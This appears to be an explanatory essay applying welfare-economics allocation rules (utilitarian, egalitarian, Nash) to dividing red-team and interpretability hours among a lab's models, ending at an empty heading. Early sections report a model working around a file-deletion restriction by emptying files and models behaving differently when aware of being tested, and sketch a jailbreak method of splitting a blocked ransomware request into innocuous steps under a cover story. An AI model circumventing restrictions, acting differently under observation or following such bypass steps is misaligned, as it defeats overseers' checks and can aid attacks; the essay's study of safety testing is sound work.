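# Dividing red-team and interpretability hours among frontier models: utilitarian and egalitarian rules compared

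## What is being divided, and the two rules for dividing it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. The companies that build these models, usually called labs, employ specialists to look for dangers in them before and after release. This work includes red-teaming, which means testing a model by attacking it or provoking harmful behaviour, so that the lab finds weaknesses before others exploit them. It also includes interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity to learn what it represents and why it behaves as it does. A large lab has more models than its experts can study in depth, so someone has to divide the experts' hours among the models, by a stated rule or by habit.

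A standard problem in welfare economics is how to divide a good among several recipients when the same amount helps some more than others, such as a scarce medicine among patients with unequal chances of recovery. The utilitarian rule divides the good to maximize the total benefit. The egalitarian rule divides it to make the worst-off recipient as well off as possible. Here the good is expert time, and the models are recipients only for bookkeeping purposes, since the benefit goes to the people a model's failure would have harmed.

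### What an hour of each consists of

Suppose a red-teamer wants to know whether a model will help encrypt the files on somebody else's server, as ransomware does. The tester asks outright, and a classifier (a separate AI system that watches for misuse) blocks the answer. The tester goes back to the point before the block and breaks the job into steps that look like ordinary system administration, then starts afresh with a cover story. An hour of this produces many failed transcripts and perhaps one that worked, which an engineer can use to repair the classifier. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described an automated version of this routine, in which an AI attacker had up to 400 turns to complete a short hacking task, restarting or rewinding whenever the safeguards stopped it. Testers most want to find a universal jailbreak, one method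 that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bug bounty without finding one.

In an hour of interpretability work, a researcher starts with a model's internal activity. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity into many separate patterns, called features. Researchers label each feature according to the text on which it becomes active. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on a safety report that Anthropic published in April 2026, describes a model that was working around a restriction on files by proposing to empty them instead of deleting them. As it did so, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active on words such as "dishonest". A researcher might spend an hour reading that transcript alongside its features, checking whether the label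 is right and whether the same pattern appears elsewhere.

The next step is usually to alter the model's internal representations. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic damped the representations associated with being tested, then reran its behavioural tests. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Claude Opus 4.6*, his review of the model's safety report. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, chiefly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, while other tests showed little effect. A red-teamer looking only at the model's answers would have had trouble finding even this small effect, because being tested had distorted the model's behaviour.

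### One lab's models

A single lab may have to cover several models. Anthropic, for example, released its newest and most capable model on November 9, 2026 under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations with a legitimate need in those fields can apply for Mythos. Next in capability are Opus 5.5, which the company recommends for most everyday work, then Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

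Older models stay in service alongside new ones. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page listed 16 Claude model names as active and two as deprecated, meaning the two still work but Anthropic no longer recommends them. In three cases, a Fable name and a Mythos name refer to the same model, so the 18 names cover 15 distinct models.

| Family | Newest | Older, still in service |
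|---|---|---|
| Fable and Mythos | 5.2 | 5.1, 5, Mythos Preview (deprecated) |
| Opus | 5.5 | 5, 4.8, 4.7, 4.6, 4.5 (deprecated) |
| Sonnet | 5.5 | 5, 4.6 |
| Haiku | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The older models in the right-hand column still need testing. When Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a request, another model usually answers it. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. These two older models are used because they are less capable than Fable 5.2, but a lab that tested only its newest release would neglect the models that handle its most suspicious requests.

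Labs also build models that they never release to the public. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed one that it calls Model 2, which was apparently more powerful than the best Mythos model of the time and which it had no plans to release. Its staff were already using the model heavily for coding, for agentic work (long tasks that a model does on its own) and for generating data. The company told Axios that it trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions" that it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Outside attackers cannot reach such a model through the public service, but a model that writes a lab's own code can do harm without an attacker. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), on which the Axios story was based, has separate passages on how it covers unreleased models and on models other than Mythos 5 and Model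 2.

Even "one model" can be counted in different ways. Labs save snapshots of a model during training and keep special versions, such as a "helpful-only" one without safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (a system card is the safety report that accompanies a release) reports most results for the final snapshots. It uses Mythos for tests of raw capability and Fable for tests of what an ordinary user would encounter. Interpretability work on the weights, the numbers that training produces, applies to both because they have the same weights. An attack on Fable's classifiers reveals much less about Mythos, which runs without some of them. The pair therefore counts as one model for interpretability and as something closer to two for red-teaming.

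### Why expert hours stay scarce

AI now does a good part of the testing, at a scale no human team could match. Anthropic's broadest test of how a model behaves is an automated audit. One AI model invents users and tool results to try to get the target model to misbehave, and another scores what happened. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, from the same set of notes on the April 2026 report, gives a figure of 2,300 sessions for each model tested, with scores on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour.

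It has not, partly because the tooling still depends on human work. People wrote the about 1,150 scenarios behind the 2,300 sessions, and the list has to keep changing as models do. For Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, but conceded in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the testing "still has limits".

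Tests also stop being useful once every new model gets close to full marks, because they can no longer tell a stronger model from a weaker one. Evaluators call such tests saturated. In assessing Model 2, Anthropic wrote that its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in capability and that it was less sure of its assessment as a result. When automated tests saturate, evaluators rely on judgement instead. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed how Anthropic had decided in February 2026 whether its models could automate AI research. Most of the relevant tests had saturated, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the decision was based primarily on a survey of 16 staff members.

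The AI evaluators also pose a subtler problem. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that they come largely from the same model family as the model they evaluate, so agreement between them may reflect shared assumptions. The critique claims that some verdicts are firmer than the methods allow, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. That seems right, and it means human testers can do something that more automated sessions of the same kind cannot.

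Some tests need people because people are part of what they measure. To find out how far Mythos 5.2 could help with dangerous biology, Anthropic gave specialist teams long research tasks to do with the model's help and had graders assess their reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results showing that 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario, and 14 of the 16 in the other, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. If every participant used the full 16 hours, a single exercise for a single model took 512 hours of skilled work, excluding grading. A lab cannot easily hire more people for this work, because the exercises help determine whether a model could stand in for rare expert talent, and judging that takes some of the same rare experts.

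The list of models is growing because earlier models stay on it when new ones are released. Anthropic released three Fable models between June and November 2026, and its tentative retirement dates for the models in service are mostly a year or more after release. Each release brings new tests covering catastrophic risks, hacking, harmful requests, the safety of agents and alignment (whether the model's behaviour matches what its makers intend).

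### Two rules, and a third that resembles one of them

An example with invented numbers best shows the difference between the rules. Suppose a lab has four hours to divide between models A and B, and measures benefit by the number of problems that testers find and engineers then fix. On A, testers find eight problems in the first hour, six in the second, four in the third and two in the fourth. On B, they find half as many each hour: four, three, two and one.

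| Hours on A | Hours on B | Problems fixed in A | Problems fixed in B | Total | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 14 | 7 | 21 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The utilitarian rule looks only at the total and picks three hours for A and one for B, which fixes 22 problems. The egalitarian rule looks only at the lower of the two benefits and picks one hour for A and three for B, because then neither model has fewer than eight problems fixed. (If the lab could split hours more finely, the egalitarian division would bring the two models level.)

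Splitting the hours equally, two each, is a third rule, easily confused with the egalitarian one because both sound fair. An equal split ignores what the hours achieve, and here it leaves B with half the benefit that A gets. The egalitarian rule usually aims at equal outcomes, and will divide the hours very unequally to reach them. A manager who gives every model the same testing budget is following neither the utilitarian nor the egalitarian rule, although the budget may be sensible for other reasons, such as ease of administration.

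The same example supplies three of the terms that the problem needs:

- *Productivity* is how much benefit a given number of hours yields on one model compared with another. A is twice as productive as B.
- *Diminishing returns* means that each further hour on the same model yields less than the one before. On A, the yield falls from eight problems in the first hour to two in the fourth.
- The *marginal return* is the benefit of one more hour on a given model. After two hours on A, it is four problems.

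Productivity depends on both the model and its testers, so a low figure is ambiguous. Testers may find little in B because it has few faults, because its faults are well hidden, or because nobody on the team knows the field in which B is weak. A count of problems also gives a rude answer the same weight as a recipe for a nerve agent. The benefit a lab should care about is therefore the reduction in risk, which takes two more terms to calculate.

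- *Baseline risk* is the expected harm from a model before the hours in question are spent on it. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of contributing to a disaster that would cost $500 million, its baseline risk is $10 million.
- *Residual risk* is the expected harm that remains after the hours are spent and the problems found are fixed. If the work on that model removes 40 per cent of the risk, the residual risk is $6 million.

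The definition should include fixing problems as well as finding them, because a red-teamer who finds a jailbreak that nobody repairs has taught the lab something but has not lowered the risk from the model. Baseline risk depends on how capable a model is, who can reach it, what they use it for and which safeguards are in place. Opus 4.8, which regularly receives flagged requests, could therefore in principle have a higher baseline risk than a more capable model that few people use.

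Suppose an hour of testing achieves more on one model than on another. A utilitarian would give more hours to the first model, since they do the most good there. An egalitarian would worry about the second, which needs more hours to reach the same standard and may get hardly any under the utilitarian rule. A result in welfare economics supports both views for recipients whose benefits differ by a constant ratio, as those of A and B do. However, that result concerns benefits received. If a lab counts residual risk instead, its worst-placed model may be one on which testing goes quickly.

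## The constant-ratio result and what it assumes

The economist Hervé Moulin, in *Fair Distribution*, a chapter of the 2003 textbook *Fair Division and Collective Welfare*, states the result for people who share a cake. Hours can take the place of cake. If recipient i gets y_i hours, the benefit is

a_i · u(y_i)

where u, the same function for everyone, describes how benefit grows with hours, and a_i is the recipient's own productivity. Because a_i multiplies u whatever the number of hours, a recipient with twice the productivity of another gets twice the benefit from one hour, from ten and from a hundred. Moulin titles the example "Constant Utility Ratios" for that reason.

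The function u is zero at zero hours and rises with every further hour. It is strictly concave, so its slope u′ falls as hours increase, which represents diminishing returns. The marginal return on recipient i is productivity times the slope, a_i·u′(y_i).

### From two rules to two opposite splits

Suppose that some division of the hours leaves one recipient with more benefit than the others. Taking a few minutes from that recipient and spreading them over the rest raises the lowest benefit, so the division cannot have been the egalitarian one. Improvements of this kind run out only when all the benefits are level:

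a_i · u(y_i) = a_j · u(y_j) for every pair i and j

A division that equalizes benefits always exists here, since every benefit starts at zero and no recipient starts above the common level. Let i be the more productive of recipients i and j. For the products to be equal, u(y_i) must be smaller than u(y_j). Since u rises with hours, y_i must also be smaller than y_j, so the egalitarian rule gives the more productive recipient fewer hours.

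The utilitarian rule yields to the same kind of argument, applied to marginal returns. If the next few minutes would achieve more on i than on j, moving them from j to i raises the total. The total is at its largest when no such move is left:

a_i · u′(y_i) = a_j · u′(y_j)

Again let i be the more productive recipient. Now u′(y_i) must be the smaller slope. Because the slope falls as hours accumulate, the utilitarian rule gives the more productive recipient more hours.

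The egalitarian rule equalises benefits across models, while the utilitarian rule equalises marginal returns. They divide the hours differently because u rises with hours and u′ falls.

Moulin also assumes, in a footnote, that the slope of u is infinite at zero. The first minute on any recipient is then worth more than a later minute anywhere else, so every recipient gets some time. Without this condition, the utilitarian rule can leave a weak recipient with nothing. In the earlier four-hour example, a lab with only two hours would spend both on A, because even the second hour on A fixes more problems than the first hour on B.

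### Exact shares

To get numbers, one has to choose a particular u. Hooker, in *Optimality Conditions for Distributive Justice*, uses a power of the amount received, u(y) = y^p. With p between 0 and 1 returns diminish, and they diminish faster the smaller p is. The marginal return on recipient i is then p·a_i·y_i^(p−1). Setting these equal across recipients and solving for the hours gives Hooker's formula:

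utilitarian hours are proportional to a_i^(1/(1−p))

The egalitarian shares follow from Moulin's condition in the same way. Setting a_i·y_i^p equal across recipients gives:

egalitarian hours are proportional to a_i^(−1/p)

When p is one half, u is the square root, and the exponents are 2 and −2. A recipient twice as productive as another gets four times as many hours under the utilitarian rule and a quarter as many under the egalitarian one.

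Hooker's exponent is never less than 1, so the utilitarian split is always at least as unequal as the productivities. According to the abstract of the journal version, *Optimality conditions for distributive justice* (2010), the inequality is "typically a good deal more" than proportional shares would produce. The abstract covers dividing resources among groups and organisations as well as individuals, so the mathematics does not require the recipients to be people.

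### The Nash rule and equal hours

Between the two stands the Nash rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, which divides the hours so that the product of the benefits is as large as possible. Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, the next chapter of the textbook, describes it as a sensible compromise. A product is largest when its logarithm is largest, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The quantity to maximise is therefore

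(sum of log a_i) + (sum of log u(y_i))

The first sum is the same however the hours are divided, so the productivities don't affect the division. The second sum counts every recipient's hours in the same way, and because returns diminish, it is largest when all recipients get the same number of hours. The Nash rule therefore splits the hours equally, however unequal the productivities are.

The four-hour example confirms this. Spending two hours on each model fixes 14 problems in A and 7 in B, for a product of 98, while the utilitarian and egalitarian splits both give 72. A manager who gives every model the same testing budget is therefore following a recognised rule, provided that productivity ratios are constant.

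Moulin illustrates the point with colleagues who share one radio and each like one station. The Nash rule gives each station air time in proportion to its number of fans, regardless of how much they enjoy the music. Whether that is a merit depends on what the multiplier stands for. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) argues that a rule that ignores each recipient's scale arguably excludes the comparisons needed to judge fairness. If a problem in one model is a hundred times as harmful as a problem in another, and a lab records this by multiplying the first model's benefits by a hundred, the Nash rule ignores that factor, as it does everything else in a_i.

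### Three models and 210 hours

Suppose models A, B and C have productivities of 4, 2 and 1, u is the square root function, and the lab has 210 hours. The utilitarian rule divides the hours in proportion to the squares of the productivities, 16 to 4 to 1, so A gets 160 hours, B gets 40 and C gets 10. The egalitarian rule reverses the ratio, so A gets 10 hours, B gets 40 and C gets 160.

| Rule | Hours on A, B, C | Benefits on A, B, C | Total benefit | Lowest benefit |
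|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 160, 40, 10 | 50.6, 12.6, 3.2 | 66.4 | 3.2 |
| Nash | 70, 70, 70 | 33.5, 16.7, 8.4 | 58.6 | 8.4 |
| Egalitarian | 10, 40, 160 | 12.6, 12.6, 12.6 | 37.9 | 12.6 |

With the first row's split of 160, 40 and 10 hours, one more hour is worth about 0.16 on each of the three models, so moving an hour from one model to another would gain nothing. After the egalitarian split, another hour would add 0.63 on A and only 0.04 on C.

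Model B gets 40 hours under both rules, well short of an equal share of 70. The constant-ratio result ranks the recipients by hours, but it doesn't establish whether a recipient in the middle of the ranking gets more or fewer hours than under an equal split.

Glazner and Leshem (2026), in *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, describe the same opposition, with egalitarian allocations favouring the "poorer" recipients and utilitarian ones the "richer". They use the "price of fairness", which is the share of the greatest possible total that a fair allocation gives up. Here that share is 43 per cent for the egalitarian rule and 12 per cent for the equal split. The utilitarian rule disadvantages C, which gets a quarter of the benefit it would get under the egalitarian rule.

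These figures depend heavily on how fast returns diminish. The next table keeps the productivities and the 210 hours, and changes only p.

| p | Utilitarian hours on A, B, C | Egalitarian hours on A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (returns fall quickly) | 135, 54, 21 | 1, 12, 197 |
| 0.5 | 160, 40, 10 | 10, 40, 160 |
| 0.75 (returns fall slowly) | 197, 12, 1 | 21, 54, 135 |

When returns fall quickly, extra hours on A soon add little, so the utilitarian split becomes more even. The egalitarian split becomes less even, because C needs far more hours to catch up. When returns fall slowly, the reverse holds. A lab that knows its productivities but has only a vague idea of p therefore knows which model should get more hours under each rule, but little about how many more.

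Intermediate rules are available too. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* discusses a family of them, called alpha-fairness, in which a single number α sets the weight on equality. The utilitarian rule is the case α = 0, the Nash rule is α = 1, and the egalitarian rule is the limit as α grows without bound. Putting constant-ratio benefits into that family and solving gives hours proportional to

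a_i^((1−α)/(1−p(1−α)))

When α is below 1, the exponent is positive and models where hours are more productive get more of them. Above α = 1, which is the Nash rule, the exponent is negative and the order reverses. In the 210-hour example, the three models get 104, 65 and 41 hours when α is one half, and 41, 65 and 104 when α is 2.

The number α also sets an exchange rate between recipients' benefits. If one recipient has four times the benefit of another, the rule allows the first to lose up to 4^α units for each unit the second gains. For the Nash rule, the rate is four to one. At 70 hours each, A has four times C's benefit, and if a few minutes move from A to C, A loses exactly four times what C gains. The move is therefore neither better nor worse under the Nash rule, and the equal split stands.

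### Sen's objection and the reply to it

C is a quarter as productive as A, so the utilitarian rule gives C a sixteenth of A's hours, which produce a sixteenth of A's benefit. In *Equality of What?* (1979), the economist Amartya Sen objected to this outcome where the recipients are people. He imagined a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any level of income as somebody who is very easily pleased. A utilitarian would give the disabled person less money to maximise total utility. This leaves the disabled person "doubly worse off", with less utility from any given income and a smaller income as well.

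Sen had already turned the complaint into a principle, the weak equity axiom, in *On Economic Inequality* (1973). It requires that if one person would be worse off than another whenever their incomes were the same, that person must get more income. Matsuyama's *Equality of Capabilities and the Weak Equity Axiom* recounts that Sen published a weaker version a year later, in *Rawls versus Bentham* (1974), which requires only that the worse-off person get no less. The utilitarian rule violates both versions, and Sen's proof uses the constant-ratio case, in which one person's welfare is a fixed fraction of the other's. The Nash rule gives equal shares in this case, which satisfies the 1974 version but not the 1973 one.

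Sen limited the claim in his 1979 lecture. A person who is badly off need not be bad at using extra money. Someone in pain may gain more from the next hundred dollars than a healthy person would, and then the utilitarian rule rightly favors the person in pain. The objection applies only when someone has both low total welfare and little to gain from a further unit. Constant ratios guarantee that the two go together, because the single number a_i determines both. Sen also conceded that the axiom demands more than the argument needs, since a rule could give some weight to disadvantage and some to efficiency and still not be utilitarian.

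In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973), Kenneth Arrow raised the opposite objection to the egalitarian rule. Under that rule, even a slight gain to the worst-off person outweighs any loss to people better off, so long as the loss does not push them below the worst-off. In Arrow's example, the rule would apparently require a medical procedure that keeps patients barely alive, with little satisfaction, even though paying for it reduces everyone else to poverty.

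The 210-hour example becomes just as extreme if C's productivity falls from 1 to 0.1. The egalitarian rule then gives C more than 209 hours, B half an hour and A eight minutes. Total benefit is 4.3, against 64.8 under the utilitarian rule. Sen accepted this criticism too. When dividing benefits between two people, an egalitarian prefers 3 and 2 to 4 and 1, and prefers it just as firmly to 10 and 1, because egalitarians ignore how much the better-off person gives up.

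The philosopher John Rawls, whose work made the egalitarian rule prominent, answered that such cases do not arise in practice, because the fortunes of the best and worst placed in a real society tend to rise together. Arrow replied that if this were so, the choice between the two rules would not matter, since both would lead to the same policies. Rawls's defence does not apply to dividing a fixed number of hours, because every hour given to C comes out of A or B.

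### When the recipient is a model

Sen's objection depends on someone being badly off. A person with little welfare has a complaint that more income partly answers. Finding few problems in a model is not grounds for a similar complaint, and may simply mean that the model is sound. Even if models have welfare, the number of jailbreaks found in them would be a poor measure of it. Applied literally, the egalitarian rule would keep testers working on the soundest model until they had fixed as many problems there as in the least sound one, which would be a poor use of their time.

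The objection does return when different models serve different people. Suppose C's users mostly speak a language that hardly any red-teamer knows. Testers find little per hour, so the utilitarian rule gives C few hours, and a group that testers already served badly ends up with the least tested model. This is Sen's case with C's users in place of the disabled person. The objection does not apply to a danger such as help with a biological weapon, whose victims need not have used any model. If the same public bears the risk from A, B and C, shifting hours between models does not take protection from any particular group, and each member of the public has reason to want the largest total protection.

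Arrow's complaint carries over better to model testing. When a hospital spends heavily on a patient who gains little, the patient arguably still had a claim to treatment. Nobody has a comparable claim to see C tested, so nothing offsets the 209 wasted hours. The only good reason to keep testing C would be a suspicion that its faults are serious and well hidden. But that is a concern about the danger that remains in C, and the formula a_i·u(y_i) has no term for it.

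### What the derivation takes for granted

Only the utilitarian half of the result depends on diminishing returns. If each additional hour brought more benefit than the last, the utilitarian rule would put every hour on a single model. The egalitarian half requires only that benefit rises with hours.

Both rules also require comparing benefits between recipients. As Sen pointed out in 1974, the utilitarian rule compares gains and the egalitarian rule compares levels. A lab using the utilitarian rule has to judge whether closing a loophole in model A is worth more than closing two in model B, while a lab using the egalitarian rule has to judge which model has benefited less so far. The Nash rule needs neither comparison, but its result depends on what counts as zero benefit for each recipient. Moulin shows this with the siting of a public facility, where two reasonable choices of zero for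 each resident lead the rule to different sites. If a lab's automated tests have already found problems in every model, someone has to decide whether those problems count as part of the benefit. If they do, the Nash rule no longer guarantees equal hours.

The derivation also assumes that hours spent on one model benefit only that model. Labs have reason to doubt this, since fixing a classifier that several models share helps all of them. Suppose every fix testers make while working on C helps A and B as much as it helps C. An hour on C then counts three times in the total, as if C's productivity were 3, and the utilitarian split among A, B and C changes from 160, 40 and 10 hours to 116, 29 and 65.

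The constant-ratio result also assumes that hours are interchangeable. C is the worst use of every hour, so fairness lowers the total sharply. Glazner and Leshem study a setting in which each recipient values each item independently and at random, so an item of little use to one may suit another very well. If extremely high values are rare enough, the price of fairness shrinks towards zero as the numbers of recipients and items grow together, although in the worst case it can approach 100 per cent. Testing teams probably fall somewhere between the constant-ratio case and this random one. If a chemist finds most in one model and a network specialist in another, sending each where they do best can help both the total and the worst-placed model.

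The lab also has to know the productivities. Errors in the estimates are magnified in the split, because when p is one half the split depends on the square of each estimate. If the lab believes that C's productivity is 2 when it is really 1, the utilitarian rule gives C 35 hours instead of 10. If it believes that A's is 2 when it is really 4, the egalitarian rule gives A 35 hours instead of 10. Some errors may be deliberate. Moulin notes that recipients gain by exaggerating their productivity under a utilitarian rule and by understating it under an egalitarian one, so a lab that asks each model's own team for the estimate should expect a predictable bias. Recipients gain from neither distortion under the Nash rule.

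The most fragile assumption is the one that gives the result its name, that productivity multiplies benefit by the same factor at every level. It rules out a model on which testers do very well at first and then run out of things to find. Suppose they fix eight problems in the first hour on A, one in the second and none after that, while B yields four, three, two and one as before. With four hours to divide, the utilitarian rule now gives A one hour and B three, for a total of 17 problems. The egalitarian rule chooses the same division, which leaves neither model with fewer than eight. The two rules no longer conflict, although testing still starts off twice as fast on A. Moulin gives a related example in which the rules agree because the recipients differ in what they start with, not in how productively they use what they get.

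## Measuring the payoff as risk reduced

Testing a model benefits the people its failures would have hurt. Equalizing risk between two models matters only through its effect on people, although equal welfare between two people may be worth something in itself.

If the same public bears the risk from models A and B, everyone is safest when the sum of the two residual risks is smallest. An egalitarian who cares about equality between people rather than between models would then choose the utilitarian rule, at least if attackers do not move to whichever model is weakest. If each model endangers only its own users, an egalitarian has a reason to compare the two residual risks.

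### A formula for the risk that remains

Let r be a model's baseline risk, h the hours that testers spend on it and k its response rate. The residual risk is

r · exp(−k·h)

The formula follows from assuming only that each hour removes the same share of the remaining risk. With k = 0.02, that share is about 2 per cent. On a model with a baseline of 100 points, the first hour removes about 2 points, and an hour spent when 50 points remain removes about 1. Half the risk is gone after 35 hours and three quarters after 69. A point can stand for any unit of expected harm, such as a million dollars.

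The risk removed is the baseline minus what remains, r·(1 − exp(−k·h)). The marginal return, the slope of that expression, is

k · r · exp(−k·h)

or simply the response rate times the residual risk. A utilitarian lab multiplies those two numbers for each model and puts the next hour where the product is largest. It stops favouring one model over another once the products are level.

A utilitarian who maximizes the total risk removed will divide the hours the same way as one who minimizes the total risk that remains. The two totals always add up to the total baseline risk, which doesn't depend on how the hours are divided.

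The choice matters a great deal for an egalitarian. One egalitarian rule removes the same number of points from every model, and another leaves the same number in every model. The two rules give the same split only if the baselines are equal. The health economics paper *Equality of what in health?* calls the first gain egalitarianism and the second outcome egalitarianism. It also reports a study in which members of the public ranked health programmes that differed in both respects, and outcome egalitarianism dominated in their answers.

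Gain egalitarianism still has a respectable history. Moulin quotes John Stuart Mill's principle that taxation should demand an equal sacrifice from everyone, which equalizes the change in people's welfare rather than their final welfare. A taxpayer can reasonably complain of having given up more than a neighbour, but it is hard to find a similar complaint about testing. People suffer from the risk that remains in a model, and they are no better off because testers removed the same amount from a safer one.

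### When one model starts out more dangerous

Suppose A has a baseline risk of 100 and B has a baseline risk of 20, both have a response rate of 0.02, and the lab has 100 hours. The inputs in this and the following examples are invented, and the splits are calculated from the formula.

| Rule | Hours on A, B | Risk removed from A, B | Residual risk of A, B | Total residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
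| Utilitarian | 90, 10 | 83.5, 3.5 | 16.5, 16.5 | 32.9 |
| Equal residual risk | 90, 10 | 83.5, 3.5 | 16.5, 16.5 | 32.9 |
| Equal hours | 50, 50 | 63.2, 12.6 | 36.8, 7.4 | 44.1 |
| Equal risk removed | 9, 91 | 16.7, 16.7 | 83.3, 3.3 | 86.5 |

The utilitarian rule and the rule of equal residual risk give exactly the same split, while the rule of equal risk removed nearly reverses it. Under that rule, testers spend 91 hours on B, which was fairly safe to begin with, and leave 83 points of risk in A. More hours would not help much. B starts with only 20 points of risk, so testers can never remove more than 20 from A. That takes about 11 hours, and every hour after that goes to B.

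The constant-ratio result still holds here. The risk removed is r multiplied by (1 − exp(−k·h)), and k is the same for both models, so they differ only in the multiplier r. A is therefore five times as productive as B at every number of hours, which is the constant ratio the result requires. As the result predicts, the utilitarian rule favours A, and an egalitarian who levels benefits favours B. The conflict disappears only when the egalitarian levels residual risk instead of benefits.

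An example in Moulin's textbook explains the agreement. The recipients all turn resources into welfare in the same way, but they start with different amounts. If recipient i starts with x_i and receives y_i, its welfare is u(x_i + y_i), where u rises at a decreasing rate. Moulin credits Mill with observing that the egalitarian and utilitarian rules then give the same division. Both bring the totals x_i + y_i as close to equal as possible. The egalitarian rule does so because welfare depends only on the total, and the utilitarian rule does so because the next unit adds the most welfare where the total is smallest.

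In the testing example, B starts at 20, where a model that began at 100 would be after 80.5 hours of testing, because 100·exp(−0.02 × 80.5) is 20. B therefore has a head start of 80.5 hours. The lab should spend its first 80.5 hours on A alone, so that A catches up, and divide the other 19.5 evenly. A then gets 90.2 hours and B gets 9.8, or 90.2 each if B's head start is counted.

Moulin also shows that, when returns diminish, the utilitarian division is itself an egalitarian division of the marginal returns with their sign reversed. With the exponential formula, the marginal return is the response rate k times the residual risk, so a utilitarian lab equalizes residual risks after weighting each by its k. The two rules can therefore disagree only if k differs between models. This holds even if one model is so safe that it gets no hours under either rule.

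One limit of the agreement is that it depends on diminishing returns, as Moulin points out. If each hour achieved more than the last, perhaps because testers needed weeks to get to know a model before they found anything, the utilitarian rule would give every hour to whichever recipient starts furthest ahead, which in testing is the safest model. Moulin finds such a rule sensible in medical triage, where half a dose each may save nobody, but it is also unstable, because a tiny change in who is ahead moves all the resources.

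The other limit is that equal residual risk in two models means equal risk per person only if the models threaten equally many people. Suppose A's failures would affect five million users and B's would affect a different one million. The baselines of 100 and 20 are then the same risk per person, so an egalitarian who wants equal risk per person would spend 50 hours on each model. The total residual risk would be 44.1 instead of 32.9. Minimizing total risk again conflicts with equalizing it, although both models respond equally well to testing.

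### When one model responds faster to testing

Now suppose both baselines are 100, and the response rate is 0.04 for A and 0.01 for B. The first hour removes about 4 points from A and 1 from B. Because the baselines are equal, equalizing the risk removed also equalizes the residual risk, so there is only one egalitarian split.

A utilitarian lab works only on A until A's marginal return falls from 4 to 1, where B's has remained. This takes ln(4)/0.04, or about 35 hours. After that, the lab splits its time to keep the two marginal returns equal as they decline. A's declines four times as fast per hour spent, so B needs four times as many hours. The lab therefore gives A 12 minutes of each further hour and B 48.

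| Total hours | Utilitarian hours on A, B | Residual risk of A, B | Egalitarian hours on A, B | Residual risk of each | Share of risk removed that equality costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20, 0 | 44.9, 100 | 4, 16 | 85.2 | 46% |
| 50 | 38, 12 | 22.1, 88.4 | 10, 40 | 67.0 | 26% |
| 92 | 46, 46 | 15.8, 63.2 | 18, 74 | 47.9 | 14% |
| 200 | 68, 132 | 6.7, 26.6 | 40, 160 | 20.2 | 4% |
| 400 | 108, 292 | 1.3, 5.4 | 80, 320 | 4.1 | 1% |

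The utilitarian split is equal at about 92 hours, and above that the less responsive model gets more. With 200 hours, both rules give B more hours, but by different amounts. The price of fairness, shown in the last column, is nearly half when hours are scarce and almost zero when they are plentiful.

The reversal happens because testers can't remove more risk from a model than it has. Ten hours on each model remove about 3.5 times as much risk from A as from B. The ratio falls to 1.6 after 100 hours each and 1.2 after 200. It keeps falling towards 1 because each model starts with 100 points of risk and testers eventually remove nearly all of them. The constant-ratio result does not apply because productivity no longer multiplies the benefit by the same factor at every level.

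Once both models are getting hours, the utilitarian rule still always leaves B with four times A's residual risk, because the rule equalizes k times the residual risk and A's k is four times B's. If B's users are a separate group, they can object to this outcome even in the rows where B gets most of the hours. If the same public bears both risks, it has no grounds for complaint, because at 200 hours the utilitarian split leaves a total risk of 33.3 points, compared with 40.4 under the egalitarian split.

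The Nash rule also becomes less simple when applied to the risk removed. It still gives equal hours when only the baselines differ. But with response rates of 0.04 for A and 0.01 for B, it divides 200 hours into about 63 for A and about 137 for B, which lies between the other two splits.

The phrase "an hour achieves more on this model" is therefore ambiguous. The first hour removes about k times r points of risk, so it can achieve more because the response rate k is high or because the baseline risk r is high. Model A has a baseline of 100 and a response rate of 0.04, while a third model, C, has a baseline of 400 and a response rate of 0.01. The first hour on either removes about 4 points, against 1 on B. If the lab divides 200 hours between A and B, the utilitarian rule gives A 68 of them. If it divides them between C and B, C gets 169.

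A lab therefore can't tell which of these splits is right from the first few hours' results alone. It also has to measure how quickly the yield declines. The yield halves with every 17 hours of testing on A and every 69 hours on C.

For any number of models, the utilitarian hours are

h_i = (1/k_i) · ln(k_i·r_i / λ)

where λ is the common marginal return at which the hours run out. A model for which the logarithm is negative gets no hours at all. A high response rate appears in the formula twice, with opposite effects. Inside the logarithm it raises a model's claim to early attention, and in the factor 1/k_i it lowers the number of hours that the model needs. The second effect wins when λ is small, which is to say when the lab has plenty of hours.

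### The same problem in searching for lost objects

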